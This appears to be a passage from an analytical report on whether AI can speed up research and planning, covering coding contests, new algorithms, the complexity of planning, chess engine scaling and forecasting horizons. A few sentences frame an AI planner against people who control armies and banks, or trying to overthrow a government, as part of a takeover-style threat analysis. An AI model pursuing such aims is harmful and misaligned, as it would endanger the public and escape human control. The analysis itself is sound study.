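Programming contests give a more direct comparison between human and AI researchers. In heuristic contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder, competitors write a program for an optimization problem whose best solution is infeasible to compute. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, finalists work on one problem, and the final ranking uses inputs that were not used for the provisional scores. This makes it hard to win by tuning a program to known inputs.

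In May 2025 an agent built by Sakana AI came 21st in a contest with about 1,000 people, as the company reported in *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. That summer OpenAI entered a system in the world final against 12 of the top-ranked human programmers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Polish programmer beats OpenAI's custom AI in 10-hour marathon*. OpenAI's system led for most of the ten hours but came second to Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho. GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions?* gives the scores as about 1.81 trillion points for Dębiak and 1.65 trillion for OpenAI's system, a lead of 9.5 per cent. Sakana's agent later won an ordinary contest, AHC058, against 804 people, using computation that Sakana AI says cost 1,300 dollars.

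OpenAI's system won the 2026 heuristic final decisively, although the organizers had chosen a problem they hoped would suit people. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) calls the margin hard to quantify and gives no percentage. Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few days beyond the two-day contest to match the system's score.

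A guess in days is in some ways more useful than a percentage. Organizers invent the scoring rules for each problem, so a 9.5 per cent lead in one contest can't be compared with a lead in another, or with a saving in fuel. Days measure how much human research the AI replaced. If people would have needed five days to do what the AI did in two, the AI worked at 2.5 times their speed. With Stockfish's value of r, permanently multiplying research effort by 2.5 would eventually make software about twice as efficient.

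The contests don't show how much better programs could get, because nobody knows the best possible score. A superhuman program might be 1 per cent better than the best human one or 50 per cent better. Making expertise cheap may be worth more than further gains in the best score. A courier company whose dispatchers plan by hand could afford 1,300 dollars, but it has never been able to hire one of the twelve best heuristic programmers in the world.

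### Larger factoring records

The factoring records of September 2026 came from faster code. Since 2020, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had been one of 829 bits (250 digits). PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) describes how two engineers, each with an AI coding agent, raised the record to 862 bits and then to 896. The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics processors.

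This was a constant-factor gain, partly due to hardware. Running time still grows with the size of the number as it did before. The gain was also not exceptional by historical standards. The new record has 20 more digits than the one set six years earlier, while the rate Grace found for earlier decades, 5.5 digits a year, would have added about 33. But the engineers needed unusually little time once they had the agents.

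### Better growth rates that save almost nothing

AI is also good at finding methods with better growth rates. AtCoder's algorithm division tests this skill. Its problems have exact solutions, and an obvious method is usually too slow. In the 2026 algorithm final, which is separate from the heuristic final, OpenAI's system solved all five problems, including two that none of the twelve human finalists solved. It scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best person. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), an OpenAI researcher said the company's system couldn't have solved most of the five problems six months earlier. But contest organizers normally know an efficient method for each problem beforehand, so solving one rarely produces a new algorithm.

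AI has also found new algorithms for open research problems, though the practical gains are small so far. With the new method for subset sum, for example, a computer that could handle 100 numbers can now handle 102, ignoring constant factors.

A more famous example is the spanning tree problem, which is to connect all the points in a network using the smallest total length of links. For the four cities at the start of the report, we can take the links in order of length, shortest first, and skip any that join cities already connected. This selects CD (9), AB (10) and BC (12), for a total of 31. The problem isn't NP-hard. Most of the method's running time goes to sorting the links, and a laptop can sort a million of them in a fraction of a second.

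Theorists wanted to know whether an algorithm that makes no random choices could always solve the problem in linear time, meaning a number of steps proportional to the number of links. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan achieved linear time on average by using random choices. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle came extremely close without them. His bound contains one extra factor, which grows so slowly that it stays at about 4 or less for any network a computer could store.

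On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed that factor. In the passage Aaronson quotes on his blog, they say the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They verified, simplified and explained the result, which settles a question that had been open for decades and that some of the field's best researchers had worked on.

Hardly any user of spanning trees will notice the improvement. Removing a factor of at most about 4 helps only if the new algorithm's steps are as fast as the old one's, and Knuth's test showed that a sophisticated method for this problem can perform worse than a much older one. Even an algorithm that took no time at all would save a firm with a million links only a fraction of a second per calculation.

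A linear-time program may have existed before the new theorem. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm and proved that no other deterministic method that works by comparing lengths could be faster by more than a constant factor, but they couldn't determine how fast it was. If the new algorithm also works only by comparing lengths, then the 2002 algorithm runs in linear time too.

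## From solving stated problems to planning in the world

A delivery route is the simplest kind of plan. The van can visit its stops in any order, the map gives every distance, and the stops don't change while the solver is working. Most planning is harder because an action changes what the planner can do next, some facts are hidden, other agents have their own plans, and the planner's model of the world is partly wrong. Complexity theorists have worked out how much difficulty the actions, hidden facts and other agents add in the worst case. They have no such result for errors in the model, which limit what a planner can predict rather than what it can compute.

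### Plans too long to carry out

Classical planning is the simplest formal version of planning. A situation is a list of facts, each true or false. Every action has preconditions, which are facts it requires, and postconditions, which are facts it changes. The planner has complete information about the starting situation, and actions always have their stated effects. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that even deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and most theorists believe it also contains much harder problems.

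The extra difficulty comes from how long plans can be, as a row of switches shows. Suppose a switch turns on only when every switch to its left is on, and turning it on turns all of those off. Getting from all off to all on takes one step for one switch, three for two, seven for three, and 2^n − 1 for n. With 50 switches, the rules still fit on a page, but the shortest plan has more than 10^15 steps and would take about 36 million years at one step a second. In SAT, by contrast, a solution is never longer than the list of variables.

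A program can still decide such questions with little memory, though the running time is extremely long. To find out whether 1,024 steps can lead from one situation to another, it tries every possible halfway point and checks whether 512 steps are enough for each half. After ten halvings it is checking single steps, and it only needs to store about ten situations at a time.

This part of the hardness matters little to a planner in the world, because no person or machine could carry out a plan of 10^15 steps. If we count only plans of polynomial length, the problem is in NP, like SAT. Bylander showed that it is NP-complete in one natural case, where actions can make facts true but never false, so no plan needs more steps than there are facts.

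Few restrictions make planning easy. It stays PSPACE-complete even when each action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. It becomes polynomial if actions have no preconditions, or if each action's preconditions only require facts to be true and the action changes only one fact. A slightly modified "blocks world", in which a robot rearranges stacks of blocks, meets the second condition. The robot can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up, but finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. Bylander called his results "not encouraging" for general-purpose planners, but he was looking for methods that solve every instance quickly and deliberately left heuristics aside.

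### Hidden facts and separated agents

When actions have uncertain results, theorists model the problem as a Markov decision process, which specifies the probability of each result and a reward for each action. The planner tries to maximize expected reward over a fixed number of steps. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed how the difficulty of planning depends on what the planner can observe, and *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) extended the analysis to several agents.

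| What the planner sees as events unfold | Complexity of finding the best plan |
|---|---|
| The whole situation | Polynomial |
| Nothing | NP-complete |
| Part of the situation | PSPACE-complete |
| Several agents each see a different part | NEXP-complete |

The case in the first row can still be hard in practice, because "polynomial" there means polynomial in the number of possible situations, and 50 true-or-false facts already allow about 10^15 situations.

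Signals about the world make the best plan harder to compute, even though they can only improve the result it can achieve. Over ten days, a planner that sees nothing needs only a list of ten actions. A planner that receives one of three possible signals each day needs an action for every history of signals, and there are 88,572 such histories.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that even after unlimited computation beforehand, there is most likely no efficient way to carry out the best plan day by day. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that polynomial-time algorithms are also unlikely to guarantee a plan within any fixed factor of the best. This result leaves open how well heuristics do on typical problems, since the programs that find near-perfect delivery routes have no useful guarantee either.

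The result for several agents is the most severe. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in exponential time. It is provably larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every problem in it, even if P = NP. In the proof by Bernstein and colleagues, two agents who cannot communicate are each given a random square of an enormous grid and must name a tile for it. They are certain to succeed only if they agreed beforehand on a tiling of the whole grid in which all neighbouring tiles match. Twenty binary digits per coordinate can describe a grid of a trillion squares, so a short problem can require a huge shared plan.

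Bernstein and colleagues expect the worst-case running time to be doubly exponential. If it grew as 2^(2^n), a problem of size 5 would take about 4 billion steps and one of size 6 would take the square of that. Even with a million-fold speedup, solving the size 6 problem would take longer than solving the size 5 problem does now.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common picture of the situation, and points out that making every observation public removes the jump. This could favour AI over human organizations, because a thousand copies of a program could exchange everything they see and plan as one agent, which a thousand officials can't do. But Goldman and Zilberstein's *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) found that communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problem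 it studied, presumably because each message lowers their agents' reward and the agents must also plan when to send them. Some of these classes are much easier than NEXP, down to polynomial, especially where one agent's actions don't affect what happens to another, as is roughly the case for courier vans in separate districts.

Agents with conflicting goals add a different problem, because each one's best plan depends on the others'. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own plan. Such an equilibrium always exists when the agents' options fit in a table, but finding one is PPAD-complete even for two agents, so theorists expect no fast general method. If a trusted coordinator can recommend a move to each agent, as a traffic light does, a polynomial-time algorithm can find recommendations that no agent gains by ignoring.

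### Planning programs and language models

Researchers compare planning programs at the International Planning Competition, most recently in 2023. The programs receive a formal description of every object, action and goal. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks from eight of the competition's domains, such as transport, lifts and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They gave the tasks to three planning programs and to general-purpose language models, which had to write the whole plan without using other software. They also replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which makes no difference to the planning programs.

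| System | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (standard planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (2023 winner for speed) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (2023 winner for plan quality) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5 solved none. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (July 2025) compared nine language models with an established planning program and concluded that the models still needed such programs to perform consistently. The best scores in the table come from a model released in 2026, and newer models may well do better.

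Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks overall than any one of the three planning programs, but it didn't lead in every domain. It solved all 45 tasks in one domain, where the best planning program solved 38, but only 16 in a domain about planetary rovers, where LAMA solved 34. Using the best of the three programs in each domain would solve 253 tasks, eight more than Gemini. Memory of similar puzzles doesn't seem to explain Gemini's results. When the names in the tasks were replaced with random ones, Gemini still recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, but it solved seven fewer tasks in those four, the same drop as in the four it didn't recognize.

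On blocks-world tasks with up to 477 blocks, the language model Gemini often puts all the blocks on the table and rebuilds the stacks, which is the strategy that makes Bylander's version easy. This is an easy way to find a valid plan, but finding the shortest plan remains hard. Corrêa and colleagues tested only whether plans were valid, and they say that planning programs keep a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible.

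The planning programs also need far less computing power. They ran on one processor core and often took seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of graphics processors. The language models may be more useful for writing the problem description that a planning program works from. Corrêa and colleagues suggest combining the models' ability to work from ordinary language and incomplete descriptions with the planning programs' guarantees. Someone at a courier firm currently has to write the problem description, and a planner would gain more from writing it reliably than from searching slightly better.

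### What more computing power adds in chess

Chess adds an opponent, but the whole position stays visible. It is also the best-measured case of planning against someone trying to make the plan fail. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small neural network for two and a half days on eight graphics processors. The finished program played limited versions of Stockfish, with different amounts of search per move.

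| Positions searched per move | Rating | Points gained per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 41 |

The decline is clear even though the ratings have margins of error of about 50 points and the two largest searches followed several lines at once, which slightly weakens play. In the LessWrong discussion *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the user hippke described the same pattern in conventional engines. Doubling the computing power adds about 300 points on very slow machines, about 70 in the normal range, and about 30 after about ten doublings.

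Part of this decline comes from the way ratings work. Stockfish developers note that nearly all games between top engines are now draws, which keeps rating differences small. In their example, one engine wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79. That is a lead of 60 rating points if draws count as half a win, but about 390 if only decisive games count. In the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair reported that the gain per doubling shrinks much less if draws are left out. But draws are real results, and if perfect play leads to a draw, as chess experts generally believe, a better plan can't beat an opponent who makes no losing mistake.

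Chess engines can search far ahead mainly because they ignore most moves. A position usually has 20 to 40 legal moves, but when Stockfish 15.1 searches 50 turns deep, it examines the equivalent of only about 1.5 per turn. That is roughly 600 million sequences, instead of the 10^74 that 30 moves per turn would give. A 1,000-fold speedup adds only two turns of depth at 30 moves per turn but 17 at 1.5. Because it skips so many moves, Stockfish sometimes misses a short forced win that a cruder program would have found.

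### How much of the progress came from software

In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes on LessWrong for experiments that would separate three causes of progress in chess: better software, bigger computers, and software that is better only because it suits bigger computers. If AI systems do research with a fixed set of computers, the third cause will contribute less.

Running a new chess engine on old hardware shows how much the software has improved. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke found that Stockfish 8 would play at Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer, three years before IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him. The improvement in software was equivalent to having 100 to 1,000 times more computing power.

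The opposite experiment is harder. For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke had Stockfish play 1,000 games against Rebel, a leading program of the 1990s. Rebel lost them all, so the difference was too large to measure, just as an old solver that never finishes can't be timed. Comparing Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021 worked better. The old version needed 32 times as much computing power to match the new one, while affordable processors had become eight times faster. That eightfold increase closed 30 to 50 per cent of the gap, depending on the rating list, so software accounts for the other 50 to 70 per cent.

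Some of the software's share comes from adapting to bigger machines. *Useful data*, a collection of measurements from the Stockfish project, compares versions 14 and 17. Version 14 needs about six times as much thinking time to match version 17 in short games, and about 16 times as much in games six times as long. The new software therefore helps more when more computing power is available. The largest recent improvement was a neural network for judging positions, added in 2020. It raised the rating by about 130 points, according to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), and it needs more memory than a 1997 computer had.

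The estimate of r for Stockfish also depends on the conversion from rating points to computing power. Erdil and colleagues treated every 99 points as a doubling of efficiency and estimated r at 0.83. If a doubling corresponded to only 70 points on the same scale, r would be about 1.2, which is above the threshold for a runaway.

Several people in the LessWrong discussion doubted that lessons from chess apply to AI in general. One argued that its long, smooth record of progress is a sign that chess is atypical, since researchers can quickly solve other problems after a single insight. Christiano replied that machine learning also advances by accumulating small tricks, and that comparing many fields is better than learning from none. Chess is also unusual because both sides start with equal forces. A reader of the Stockfish benchmark asked how many missing pieces a stronger engine could make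 up for. Playing with fewer pieces would be closer to the position of an AI facing people who control the armies and the banks.

### Ten times the computing, a fixed gain

Thompson, Ge and Manso looked for the same relationship outside chess in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). In each of five fields, they found that every tenfold increase in computing power went with a roughly constant improvement.

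| Field | Improvement with ten times the computing power | Variation explained by computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts three days ahead | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
| Predicting protein shapes | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| BP's exploratory offshore wells | Success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% |

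The last two rows are weak evidence. The protein figures are based on five systems. Thompson and colleagues meant to study four oil companies but had usable data for only one. That company's success rate can't exceed 100%, so it can rise by 43 points at most twice.

The 88 per cent for chess includes much of what programmers contributed, because computers and chess programs improved together for sixty years and the comparison used computing power alone. It is therefore compatible with the engine experiments, in which software accounted for at least half of the recent progress. Thompson and colleagues argue that computing power caused the gains, and cite engineers' own tests, such as the Deep Blue team's estimate that every tenfold increase in speed added 200 points.

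Whether returns look poor also depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so the 242 points gained from a tenfold increase in computing power are a "linear" improvement in the rating but multiply the odds of winning by about four. The weather service's improvement of a third of a degree has no similar multiplying effect.

### How far ahead better data lets a planner see

Barak and Edelman's horizon is further away when errors grow more slowly. If errors double every d days, data that are s times more accurate extend the forecast by d × log2(s) days. Data that are 1,000 times more accurate therefore extend it by about ten doubling times, which is ten hours if errors double every hour and ten years if they double every year.

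Faster computers bring equally slow gains on a problem that takes 2^n steps. A better algorithm can lower the base of that exponential, but no algorithm can change how fast errors grow in the atmosphere.

An imperfect model shortens the gain further. Suppose model errors do a tenth as much harm as the original data errors. Making the data 1,000 times more accurate then reduces the total error only about elevenfold and adds about 3.4 doubling times instead of ten. The planner has to improve both its model and its instruments. More thinking may improve the model, but someone still has to build the instruments.

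In practice, forecasting the weather further ahead has taken much more computing power. Thompson and colleagues report that the average error of American three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. By their fitted lines, making four-day forecasts as accurate as the 2017 three-day ones would take about 15 times as much computing power, and five-day forecasts would take several hundred times as much. The fitted lines also reflect the better satellites and software that came with the bigger computers, so computing power alone would probably improve forecasts less.

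### Steering and choosing predictable routes

A planner that can act doesn't need to predict as far ahead. A child can keep a broom upright on one hand by watching it and moving, even though nobody can predict where a broom standing on its end will fall. Suppose an error doubles every two days. If left alone for forty days, it grows a million-fold. If the planner measures the error every morning and brings it back to its starting size, it never grows by more than 41 per cent.

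Correcting a plan along the way works only if the planner can measure and correct errors faster than they grow, and if its corrections are strong enough. A courier can reroute a van at noon, but a government that has started a war can't undo that decision, and a company halfway through building a power station can change little except whether to finish it. Correction is also harder when an opponent is working against the planner. A weaker chess engine chooses a new move every turn and still loses to a stronger one, because its opponent does too.

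The planner can also choose a course of action whose results are easier to predict. Suppose a van must deliver a parcel within 35 minutes. The short route through the centre takes 28 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and the ring road takes 32, with a standard deviation of 2. If the times follow a bell curve, the van is on time 68 per cent of the time through the centre and 93 per cent on the ring road. The planner needs only a fair idea of how unreliable each route is, not a better traffic forecast. Forecasters estimate this kind of uncertainty by running a model many times from slightly different starting points, which according to Thompson and colleagues can easily take 50 to 100 times as much computing.

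Taking the ring road makes the trip more predictable but four minutes longer on average, and some goals have no predictable route. A planner trying to win an election or overthrow a government has to deal with people whose reactions nobody has seen before. It would still benefit from breaking the plan into steps it can check, but each step gives its opponents a chance to notice.

### When small advantages add up

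A planner that can't see far ahead may still win by being slightly better many times. A player who wins 55 per cent of independent contests wins a best-of-101 series about 84 per cent of the time. In chess, a 55 per cent score corresponds to a lead of 35 rating points. Where each doubling of computing power adds 70 points, that lead takes about 40 per cent more computing power.

A player with one-fifth the advantage needs 25 times as many contests to have the same chance of winning the series. A player who wins 51 per cent of contests wins a best-of-101 series only 58 per cent of the time and needs about 2,500 contests to reach 84 per cent.

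The contests also have to be independent. Suppose a planner relies on a theory of how customers behave, and wins 65 per cent of contests if the theory is right and 45 per cent if it is wrong. If the theory is equally likely to be right or wrong, the planner wins 55 per cent of single contests, as before. But its chance of winning a best-of-101 series is now only 58 per cent, and this falls towards 50 in longer series, because the planner nearly always wins them if the theory is right and nearly always loses them if it is wrong. Deliveries in different districts on different days are mostly independent if the errors come from traffic and absent customers, but not if every van uses the same wrong map. Thousands of copies of one AI system would tend to share their mistakes too, unless they noticed early losses and changed the theory.

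How much a planner risks on each contest also matters. A planner that has a 55 per cent chance of winning each contest but risks everything every time has a 0.25 per cent chance of surviving ten. If it instead risks a tenth of its current resources each time, and wins or loses that amount, its resources typically grow by half a per cent per contest, which compounds to 66 per cent after 101 contests and about 150-fold after a thousand. Small advantages can therefore compound into very large ones, but only for a planner that can survive frequent losses and gets many chances.

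Finally, the advantage has to last. Rivals who lose repeatedly have a reason to find out why, and they may be able to buy or download what beat them. Stockfish's neural network was free from the day of its release, and chess websites adopted it within months. Draws then became more common in human tournaments. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* gives every player's access to better engine analysis as a possible explanation.
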